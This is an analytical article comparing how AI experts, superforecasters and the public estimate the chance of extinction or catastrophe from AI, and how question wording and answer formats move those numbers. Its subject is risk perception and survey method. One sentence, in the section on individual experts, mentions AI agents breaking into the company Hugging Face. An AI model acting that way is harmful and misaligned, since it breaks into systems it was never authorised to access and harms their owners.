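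For 2100, two of the AI experts gave extremely low numbers, and the rest ranged fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their answers for 2030 were much further apart, with the highest around ten billion times the lowest. The 15 general existential-risk experts agreed most, with estimates for 2100 that differed by a factor of ten to a hundred or so. The middle half of the graduates' answers on AI covered more orders of magnitude than any other group's.

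These ranges are much larger than the eightfold difference between the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians. The medians do show that the groups leaned in different directions, but knowing that someone is a superforecaster is little help in predicting their estimate. Saying that superforecasters believe the risk is 0.38 percent would be a mistake, because some thought it was zero.

In both tournament groups, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. If people with this skill are also more accurate about the distant future, their lower forecasts deserve more weight. However,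 the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Many of them have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so the score may partly measure how well they know their peers.

### What was still different

The graduates and the tournament participants answered the same questions, with the same deadlines and in the same percentage format, but under different conditions. Most obviously, the tournament participants had months to read, write and argue, while the graduates answered a survey and gave no reasons. The tournament's briefing material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5 percent.

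The debate probably did little to create the gap. Few participants changed their minds, so the medians after four months of discussion should be close to what a one-off survey of the same people would have produced. That makes the comparison with the graduates fairer than it first looks, though it doesn't remove the effect of what participants already knew or of writing out an argument before settling on a number.

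Who the graduates were matters as well. A sample that included people who never went to college might have given a different median, and nothing in this study shows in which direction. The graduates were also much less accurate than the tournament participants on the 38 short-run questions with known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

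Everyone answered in percentages, but that format may not have affected every group equally. The graduates' 2 percent depends heavily on it, because people from the same sample gave far smaller numbers when the institute asked them for odds of "1 in X". Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

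Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. The institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates. An Astral Codex Ten post made a rough correction using Metaculus, a public forecasting website, where the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 to 15 percent between the summers of 2022 and 2023. The same proportional increase would have raised the superforecasters' estimate from 2.13 percent to about 5 percent. According to the post, they probably would have moved less than that, because most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would happen after it arrived.

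## What do lay samples say when asked on their own?

Most figures for the public come from stand-alone polls, in which only ordinary people answer. Their results vary widely. Two polls of American adults, less than three months apart in 2023, found medians of about 1 percent and about 15 percent for the chance of human extinction from AI within roughly a century. The ratio between those medians is as large as the ratio between the estimates of superforecasters and AI researchers. The median for college graduates in the 2022 study was 2 percent, which falls between the two polls.

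### The 15 percent estimate

The higher figure comes from Rethink Priorities, which polled Americans on 2 and 3 June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Respondents estimated, as a percentage, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The invitation on Prolific described only "a survey about current attitudes", so people with strong views about AI had no special reason to sign up. The survey took about four minutes and paid 60 pence. The analysis covers the 2,407 of 2,503 participants who finished and passed two attention checks.

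The team adjusted the responses from Prolific's volunteers to estimate what American adults as a whole would say. It first estimated how answers vary with characteristics such as age and party. It then predicted answers for every combination of those characteristics and weighted each prediction by that combination's share of American adults, mostly using census data. The 15 percent is therefore a model's estimate for the median adult, which may differ from the median answer in the sample.

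No such correction can reach people who are never online, about 7 percent of American adults in 2021 according to the Pew Research Center. This matters little for the median. Even if all of them had answered zero, the national median would still be the answer at this point in the ranking of everyone else:

(50 − 7) / 93 ≈ 46th percentile

That is only slightly below the middle. The team also tried weights that accounted for how often people use the internet, and the results hardly changed.

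How people use the percentage scale is a bigger worry. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and the team estimates that 13 percent of adults would say there is no chance at all. In April, it had asked about extinction on a verbal scale and estimated that 66 percent of adults thought it "not at all likely". In June, it estimated that half of adults would give a probability of about 15 percent or more. If opinion was the same in both months, at least 16 percent of adults (66 + 50 − 100) would give such a probability and also choose "not at all likely". The April questions had deadlines of 10 and 50 years, which explains some of the discrepancy. But the team expects answers to depend heavily on the wording and the options, and warns that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand the implications of the numbers.

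The questionnaire may also have influenced the answers, because it asked respondents whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Anyone who read the statement before choosing a number had just learned that prominent people take the risk seriously.

The public's question asked about a narrower outcome and set a deadline. Both should have lowered the public's number, so they can't explain why it was higher than the researchers'.

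Rethink Priorities compared the public's answers with those of people who worry about AI risk and found the public "not obviously very out of step" with them. The estimates it used for comparison ranged from 2 percent, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to more than 90 percent, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, so almost any answer would fall within that range.

### A median of about 1 percent

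The lower figure comes from a poll by Public First, a British polling company. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023), in *What does the public think about AI?*, asked American adults how likely they thought it was that advanced AI could wipe out humanity within a century. Among those with an opinion, about half put it below 1 in 100, so the median was close to 1 percent. The company asked 2,003 British adults the same question that month. About half again put it below 1 in 100, and 27 percent put it at 10 percent or more, compared with 26 percent in the United States.

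The nearest researcher question is the 100-year version from the 2023 survey.

| | American public, March | American public, June | AI researchers, 100-year question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dupont and colleagues | Rethink Priorities | Grace and colleagues |
| Fieldwork | 8–19 March 2023 | 2–3 June 2023 | October 2023 |
| People answering | 2,052 polled, some with no opinion | 2,407 | 655 |
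| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Deadline | Next 100 years | By 2100 | Next 100 years |
| Median | About 1% | About 15% | 5% |
| Answered at least 10% | 26% | At least half | 41% |

The researchers' figure falls between those of the two polls, so the public appears less worried than AI researchers in the March poll and more worried in the June poll. The March comparison is less fair to the public because the researchers' figure also includes disempowerment.

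It is hard to believe that Americans changed their minds enough after March to raise the median fifteenfold, even though GPT-4 came out while the March poll was under way and the statement on extinction followed in May. Rethink Priorities asked about everyday worry over AI in both April and June, and the share of adults who worried at most "a little bit" fell only from 71 to 68 percent.

The wording doesn't explain the difference either, because it should have raised the March answers. The March question was whether AI *could* cause extinction, which is easier to agree with than whether it *would*, and its deadline was over 20 years later.

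Another possibility is that the March figures leave out people with no opinion. In their summary, Dupont and colleagues give the share who answered at least 10 percent as 19 percent instead of 26, probably because the 19 counts everyone in the sample. If so, about 73 percent of the sample (19 / 26) expressed an opinion and 27 percent didn't. If all the undecided people had answered at least 10 percent when required to name a number, the total would have been 19 + 27 = 46 percent, still short of the half or more in June. Leaving them out could account for much of the gap, but only if every one of them would have answered that way.

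The answer format probably explains more of the difference. The March results use odds at the low end ("below 1 in 100"), so respondents may have seen small odds among their choices. The 2022 graduates also gave far lower estimates when they answered in odds.

Public First then asked the people who thought extinction highly unlikely for their reasons. In the United States, 53 percent of them thought other factors were more likely to destroy human civilisation, and only 9 percent said that advanced AI wouldn't arrive within the century. In Britain, the shares were 61 and 12 percent. The more popular reason is an odd one for a low estimate, because it only compares AI with other dangers. Someone who gave nuclear war a 30 percent chance of destroying civilisation and AI 5 percent could give the same reason. Some respondents may have chosen a low probability to show that AI ranks below their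 other worries, without having a view on the probability itself.

A third figure, 9 percent, also circulates for Britain. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by a campaign group, credits Public First with the finding that British people see a 9 percent probability of extinction from AI. If this comes from the March 2023 poll, it must be a mean, since about half of the answers were below 1 percent. The published shares allow a mean anywhere between these limits:

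- Lowest: 0.50 × 0% + 0.23 × 1% + 0.27 × 10% ≈ 3%
- Highest: 0.50 × 1% + 0.23 × 10% + 0.27 × 100% ≈ 30%

The British public's mean estimate could be 9 percent. Comparing that mean with the researchers' median of 5 percent would make the public look more worried than the researchers, although the public's median was only about a fifth of the researchers' median.

### Naming causes instead of giving a number

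These polls are now more than three years old, but people still cite them. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) cited the Rethink Priorities poll of June 2023 for the public's estimates. Several other surveys have asked people which dangers could end humanity, without asking how likely each one is.

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results. An estimated 9 percent of the public would name AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change, 42 percent for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent for pandemics and 25 percent for cosmic events such as asteroid strikes.

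In 2023, YouGov, another polling company, gave people a list of dangers to choose from, and 17 percent picked AI or robots. Its respondents seem to have picked about two dangers each, while most people in the 2024 survey named three, so every share should have been lower in the YouGov poll. The share for climate change was lower, at 38 percent, but the share for AI was nearly twice as high as in the 2024 survey. Rethink Priorities speculates that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry that naming it unprompted would look silly. Every poll that asks for the probability of extinction from AI mentions AI, so the respondents include many people who had never connected the two.

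The 9 percent here is the share of respondents who named AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction, while the 9 percent on PauseAI's list is a probability, so the two are not comparable. A person who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still name AI, and someone who gives AI a 15 percent chance will leave it out if three other dangers seem more likely.

Surveys of this kind are still useful for tracking change over time because they repeat the same question. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns for awareness of existential risks, has asked a similar question since December 2022. At first, about 7 percent of its American respondents named AI. In a later round, described in the group's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, 24 percent did. The group surveys about 300 people through Prolific, with a margin of error of roughly five points, so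 chance can't explain the 17-point rise. More Americans now connect AI with extinction than in early 2023, so a poll asking for a probability today might well get different answers than it did then.

### Putting researchers' questions to other people

Asking the public the same question as researchers would remove the differences in wording. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe made an early attempt in a 2018 survey of Americans. According to *What does the public think about AI?*, a review by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), they asked people to forecast when AI would be able to complete tasks as well as humans, much as surveys of AI researchers do. The answers are forecasts of timing, which can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

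The survey does show why giving the public and experts the same wording may not be enough. Only 28 percent of respondents knew that Netflix or Amazon recommendations use AI, and 36 percent knew that Facebook photo tagging does. The answers hardly changed when Zhang and Dafoe replaced "AI" with "robots" in the question. Five years later, in the March 2023 poll, Dupont and colleagues found that at least a fifth of Americans thought human-level AI already existed. When asked to compare the most advanced AI with the intelligence of various animals, people chose a human adult more often than any other option. Those respondents may have taken "advanced AI" to mean the chatbots of the day, while a researcher would have thought of systems that don't exist yet.

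Kauk did use the researchers' general question word for word, but put it to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The models' median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Among the researchers in 2023, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

Some social scientists have used models' answers in place of human respondents', which would be a cheap way to update the 2023 polls. These results are a good reason not to do that here. The answers were far more alike than people's are, and 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect what people have already written, so using them to estimate public opinion could reproduce the published figures.

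### The Harvard audience

Kestin and Soares came closest to asking lay people the general question when they surveyed the audience before and after the Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35, and the audience asked questions for the rest of the hour. About 180 people came; 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. The results cover the 89 who answered both, about half the audience. Only four were undergraduates, and about half worked outside academia.

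Their median rose from 50 to 70 percent, counting each range as its midpoint. The rise looks dramatic partly because the middle ranges are 20 points wide, so the median could only move by 20 points or stay the same. The mean rose by only 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. A majority, 54 people, chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one.

People new to the subject changed their estimates the most after the talk. Of the 15 who had read or heard a little about it before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who described their knowledge as expert level, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them, though two people are too few to show a trend. Before the talk, familiarity with the arguments made no significant difference to the answers, so the high starting figure was not due to a well-read minority.

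The 50 percent figure can't be taken as the public's, mainly because the audience chose to attend. Kestin and Soares asked attendees whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement in its original wording, and before the talk 93 percent did. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40 percent in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Some of the difference may come from the passage of time, but an audience so far from both groups is a poor guide to what Americans in general would say.

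Telling respondents to assume that companies proceed "largely unimpeded" probably also raised their answers, though less among those who already expected governments to put few limits on companies.

Choosing from ranges also steered people towards higher numbers than filling in a blank, as the researchers had done. Only two of the seven ranges were below 20 percent, and the middle one was "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)", where an unsure person might settle.

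The audience answered two and a half years after the researchers, and the effect of that gap is harder to judge. AI became much more capable in that time, and the researchers' median had risen by December 2024. The audience's figure might also have been lower in October 2023.

The 70 percent may also be inflated because, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI threatens human existence may feel social pressure to report a higher risk. The poll was anonymous, which reduces the pressure, but the speaker was also one of the two people running the study.

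## Where do the three groups stand in the 2025 and 2026 studies?

The public gave the lowest estimate when all three groups most recently answered the same question about an AI disaster. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the American public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimates were 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In 2022, when the question was about extinction, superforecasters gave by far the lowest estimate.

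The two results are compatible, because a disaster with 50 deaths is very different from extinction. The public may be less worried than forecasters about smaller disasters but more worried than superforecasters about extinction.

### Who is on the panel

The 2026 question was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. More than half of the panel's experts are therefore economists or policy specialists, most of whom would probably not have been invited to the AI Impacts surveys.

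LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute recruited most of the public group from especially engaged participants in earlier research, then weighted their answers to match the American population. For example, if young men made up 6 percent of the group but 12 percent of adults, each young man's answer would count twice. This weighting can't correct for differences between how engaged and less engaged people answer.

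Each survey, or wave, has its own topic and stays open for three or four weeks. Waves come about once a month, and some panelists skip them. In the second wave, 277 experts (82 percent of the group), 58 superforecasters (97 percent) and 1,022 members of the public (73 percent) responded, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Panelists also write down their reasons.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion in damage

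The question about a major harm event was in the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Either the deaths or the damage would be enough, so a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

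The institute also asked when such an event would happen, assuming that it does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability for 2035:

- Experts: 0.62 × 0.5 = 31%
- Superforecasters: 0.70 × 0.5 = 35%

The superforecasters therefore thought a major harm event about as likely within nine years as the public thought it within twenty-four.

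The public's figure may be lower partly because they expect AI to matter less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the eighth wave, gives panelists' forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale of technological importance. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who had also answered in 2025, the average expected level was 8.06 for experts, 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public. The public also expected AI to become capable more slowly. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

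Although the public expected less from AI, it was also less positive about it. In the same wave, 42.0 percent of the public predicted that AI would have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters. The superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI overall, but a few weeks later they also gave the highest probability of a major harm event. These views are consistent, since many people who think cars do more good than harm also expect fatal crashes. But they mean that the groups can't be ranked on a single measure of worry about AI.

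### A catastrophe that kills one person in ten

The ninth wave also asked about a global catastrophe related to AI, using the 2022 tournament's threshold of 10 percent of humanity killed. That would be about 800 million people today, compared with 50 deaths in the other question. It would still not be extinction, since more than seven billion people could survive.

The institute asked for this probability under different assumptions about how far AI will have come by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The 2022 tournament included no such assumption, so the two sets of forecasts are only partly comparable.

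| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The LEAP experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to those the tournament's superforecasters gave in 2022 if AI progress is slow, and close to those its AI experts gave if progress is rapid. The LEAP experts' overall probability for 2100 should be between 2 and 10 percent if their estimate for the moderate scenario falls between the other two. That would put them below the 2022 AI experts, despite four more years of AI progress.

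Getting a single number would require knowing how likely each expert thought each scenario was. The 23 percent the institute reported for rapid progress in 2025 can't be used for this, because it was a forecast of how the panel would vote. Some readers also objected in 2025 that even the slow scenario was ambitious, which would leave a panelist who expects AI to stall without a suitable scenario.

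The institute describes the rise from slow to rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure is 12.5 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress (1 / 0.08). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a panelist who imagines rapid progress may also imagine fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation, and raise the probability for those reasons. Still, optimists and pessimists both wrote that speed itself was a danger because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

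The experts gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 under rapid progress. The institute also calculated what share of the total each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was 67 percent under rapid progress and about 30 percent under slow progress. These figures suggest that the experts saw the other dangers as nearly constant:

- Rapid progress: 15% − 10% = 5%
- Slow progress: 2% / 0.30 ≈ 7% in total, and 7% − 2% = 5%

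These subtractions are approximate, and the line between AI and other causes is also blurry. Panelists who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every kind of danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Someone with that view might count a pandemic as AI-related because the people who engineered the virus used a chatbot, while others would count only an attack by the AI itself.

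The experts' estimates of extinction should be lower still. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 percent for extinction from AI, a quarter of their 12 percent for an AI catastrophe. If the same ratio held for the LEAP experts, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 0.5 percent under slow progress and 2.5 percent under rapid progress. This is a guess based on a different set of experts, and should carry much less weight than a direct answer about extinction.

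Individual experts can be far from these medians. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That is at least twice the probability the median LEAP expert gave to a much less deadly event by 2050 under rapid progress. Hubinger made his remark after AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, a month after the ninth wave closed. The panel's answers may have changed since.

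Harford also describes a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050, which fits between the experts' figures for slow and rapid progress. As with Kauk's language models, that agreement may only reflect published human forecasts.

The institute's summary gives medians on the catastrophe question only for experts, so the other groups' figures may not have risen fivefold between the scenarios as the experts' did. In the tenth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress. Superforecasters and the public expected smaller changes in the same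 direction.

### Would a smaller disaster bring a response?

Panelists disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill 10 percent of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to impose protective rules. They therefore treated a high chance of a disaster that kills 50 people as a reason to lower the probability of one that kills 800 million. The institute doesn't say which groups made this argument, but it would explain how superforecasters can consider a major harm event very likely and extinction very unlikely.

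The argument depends on governments acting in time. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order doesn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

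Experts also expected rapid progress to bring more nonlethal harms. They predicted that the FBI would record $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 under rapid progress, compared with $46 billion under slow progress. Assuming rapid progress, they gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

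### Ratings instead of probabilities

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave both the public and experts short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years, including that AI "destroys humanity". Participants rated how likely each statement was to come true on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen".

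The public sample was 1,100 people from a German survey panel, with quotas to approximate the population by age, gender, social status and region. To recruit experts, the team wrote to about 450 AI researchers, including its own contacts, and asked them to forward the invitation. It kept 119 responses, 77 of them from Germany. Eleven of the experts reported only basic knowledge of AI. The experts answered in English and the public in German, so the wording wasn't strictly identical.

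Brauner and colleagues converted the six points to a scale from −100, meaning that everyone chose "will not happen", to +100.

| In 10 years, AI... | Experts' likelihood rating | Public's likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 |
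| controls what messages we receive | +65.0 | +51.9 |

The gap on "destroys humanity" was among the largest in the study. On the original scale, with its steps evenly spaced, the experts' average was 1.6 and the public's was 3.0. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts (119 × 15 / 71) and 232 members of the public rated this one. Could the gap be due to chance? Suppose that answers to this statement varied as much as answers to the survey as a whole, with standard deviations of about 67 points. The standard error of the difference would then be:

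√(67.4² / 25 + 66.7² / 232) ≈ 14 points

The gap is 56 points, four times as large, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance alone. It's harder to tell what it means for probabilities. If the ratings were naively converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the public would seem to see a 40 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity within ten years, and the experts a 12 percent chance. Rethink Priorities' figure of 15 percent for Americans covered a much longer period.

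The steps on the scale don't correspond to percentages. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and someone who believes it is 3 percent could both choose the lowest step. Brauner and colleagues also deliberately left out a neutral midpoint, so people with no idea have to lean one way or the other. Many of them would choose the third or fourth step, so an average of 3.0 can come from uncertainty as easily as from a widespread belief that extinction is fairly likely. It would also result if half of the respondents chose 1 and the other half chose 5.

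The other ratings show that participants didn't take the scales literally. When asked whether it would be positive or negative if AI destroyed humanity, the public gave an average of −43.4 on a scale that goes down to −100, and the experts gave −80.8. It's hard to believe that ordinary Germans see the end of humanity as only moderately bad. On personal risk, the experts rated the destruction of humanity at 30.7 and AI "knows everything about me" at 74.4, although the first would presumably kill them. They must have considered how unlikely it was, so their risk ratings mix probability with harm. Brauner and colleagues say that the ratings capture emotional reactions more than careful thought, and that differences between the groups are more informative than the absolute scores.

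Those differences can still show which group thinks an outcome is more likely and how each group ranks the outcomes. The German public rated AI destroying humanity within ten years as less unlikely than the experts did, and the two groups mostly agreed on which of the 71 developments were more likely (a correlation of 0.73). But the ratings can't show whether the public's probability is twice or a hundred times the experts', and they can't be compared with a median from LEAP.

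Other comparisons of experts and the public are less relevant to extinction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys by the Pew Research Center and LEAP, among others, reports wide gaps between the two groups' views on employment, the economy and healthcare. These results don't show which group thinks extinction is more likely, because someone can expect AI to destroy many jobs and still consider extinction impossible.

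### Does the order of the groups reverse?

LEAP gives good evidence for the first half of the pattern, that the public is less worried than experts and superforecasters about moderate harm. All three groups answered the same question, and the public's median was about half that of either other group. But this is a single question that combines deaths with financial damage, and the public might have answered differently if it had been about deaths alone.

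The evidence that the public is more worried than superforecasters is weaker. In 2022 the college graduates' median for extinction from AI was about five times the superforecasters', but LEAP's public panel is made up of different people. The German study had no superforecasters. It is unclear whether the public is also more worried than experts, since the German public gave higher ratings than the experts, while the 2022 graduates' median was slightly below the AI experts'. The LEAP catastrophe question would be a better test because the same panel answered both it and the question about 50 deaths.

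A reversal wouldn't necessarily mean that the public has a special fear of extinction. In the German study, the public's average likelihood ratings were much closer together than the experts'. People who stay near the middle of a scale will rate things lower than experts do when experts think them likely, and higher when experts think them nearly impossible. The ratings for job losses and for the destruction of humanity fit this pattern. However, the public rated AI escaping human control above the midpoint (+18.1) and the experts rated it below (−24.2). Staying closer to the middle can't explain ratings on opposite sides of it, so the two groups seem to have really disagreed about loss of control.

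*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from 2024 that its two authors reposted in 2026, argues that estimates of extinction risk from AI aren't based on any validated method and give vague intuitions a false precision. One of the two advises LEAP and considers the panel extremely valuable, since the objection is to forecasts of extinction, not to forecasting in general. The catastrophe figures seem open to the same objection, as nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on that scale either. The 50-death forecasts are easier to test, because we will know the outcome by the end of 2050. If such an event happens by then, the outcome will favour the superforecasters' median over the public's by a factor of 2 (0.70 / 0.35). If it doesn't, the outcome will favour the public's by about 2.2 (0.65 / 0.30). Survival to 2100 would separate the 2022 extinction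 forecasts by a factor of only 1.03.

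## How far does the answer format alone move the numbers?

In the 2022 survey, college graduates gave a median chance of 2 percent that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked the same people for odds instead of a percentage, and their median was 1 in 30 million. That drop is far larger than any gap between the medians of the public, experts and superforecasters. If the three groups would react differently to a new format, their ranking may depend partly on the institute's choice to ask for percentages.

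### One sample, two formats

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. He wanted to see whether familiar rare events would help them. In the follow-up survey, participants first read a list of ten events with their probabilities, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of each risk by filling in X in "1 in X".

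| Median chance by 2100 | Typed percentage | "1 in X" after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The ratio for AI is the first answer divided by the second:

0.02 / (1 / 30,000,000) = 0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

With the new answer format, the median graduate's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, a third of the chance that a given baby becomes president. In a world of eight billion people, those estimates imply 160 million and about 270 expected deaths. Estimates for a global catastrophe also fell sharply.

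The graduates' answers in the two formats contradict each other by more than rounding can explain. In the percentage survey, their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000. That is 300 times as high as the odds they later gave for 2100, although any extinction by 2030 would also count as extinction by 2100. The 2030 median also shows that at least half of the graduates were willing to type a very small percentage, so difficulty expressing chances below 1 percent doesn't fully explain their answer of 2 percent for 2100.

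In a third format, the graduates estimated the year humanity would end. Their median answer, which Williams gives as 2500, implies a chance of about 11 percent by 2100. Depending on the format, the graduates' view of extinction from any cause could therefore be 11 percent, 5 percent or 1 in 15 million, and the highest is more than 1.5 million times the lowest.

These formats also change how the public compares with experts and superforecasters. The graduates looked more pessimistic than both groups when all three gave a year, but fell between them when all three gave percentages. Comparing the graduates' odds with the other groups' percentages would make the graduates look about 900,000 times less worried about AI than the AI experts and 114,000 times less worried than the superforecasters. That comparison is invalid because the formats differ, but a reader who saw only the final numbers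 in two separate articles wouldn't know that.

AI's share of the total risk changed much less. It was 40 percent when the graduates typed percentages and 50 percent when they gave odds (15 / 30). They apparently kept roughly the same view of how AI compares with other dangers but expressed it on a different scale.

In a 2023 YouGov poll that offered verbal answers and set no deadline, 70 percent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear war would cause the end of the human race, and 44 percent thought so of AI. The graduates had given each danger 2 percent. Because the two groups were different people, this is only weak evidence that people can rank dangers differently on a verbal scale than in percentages.

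### Odds or examples?

The institute changed the format from percentages to odds and added the list of examples at the same time, so the two medians don't show which change had the larger effect. All the participants also gave percentages first, and some may have taken the second request, with its list of rare events, as a hint that their first answers were too high.

People who discussed the result online disagreed about the cause. One commenter thought the examples mattered more because of anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to numbers they have just seen, so a list with several very rare events would lower their answers. Another expected the effect to persist with hardly any examples, because people are used to seeing odds in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts. On this view, percentages also act as an anchor, raising answers towards the range between 1 and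 99. The same commenter suspected that some people want to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and write whatever number conveys this in the given format.

Karger recalled an exchange that fits the last suggestion. On a *New York Times* podcast, a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15 percent. That is also the median that Rethink Priorities estimated for American adults in June 2023. If an optimist can answer 15 percent, a median of 15 percent doesn't show that the public is alarmed.

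Karger hoped that examples teach people how the scale works, which would make their later answers more accurate. During the interview, he tested this by asking Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and the true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Her first guess was at least 20 times too low, and her second was within a factor of 1.4. One guess by one person proves little, as Karger acknowledged, but here an example of a rare event moved an estimate up, towards the truth, so examples don't necessarily lower every answer.

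The institute later repeated the survey with a list that left out the rarest events, and several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. This is the best evidence that the examples themselves affect people's answers. These answers are also hard to read as probabilities, because they depended on where the researchers had ended the list. Karger said these respondents might be badly miscalibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low, and he wasn't sure how to treat them.

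A cleaner experiment would vary the format and the examples separately. The commenter who blamed the examples proposed two new versions of the question. One would list rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for death by lightning. The other would ask for odds but list only fairly common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. Together with the versions the institute has already used, they would fill in most of this table:

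| | No examples or common ones | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Typed percentage | 2% (no examples) | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 30 million |

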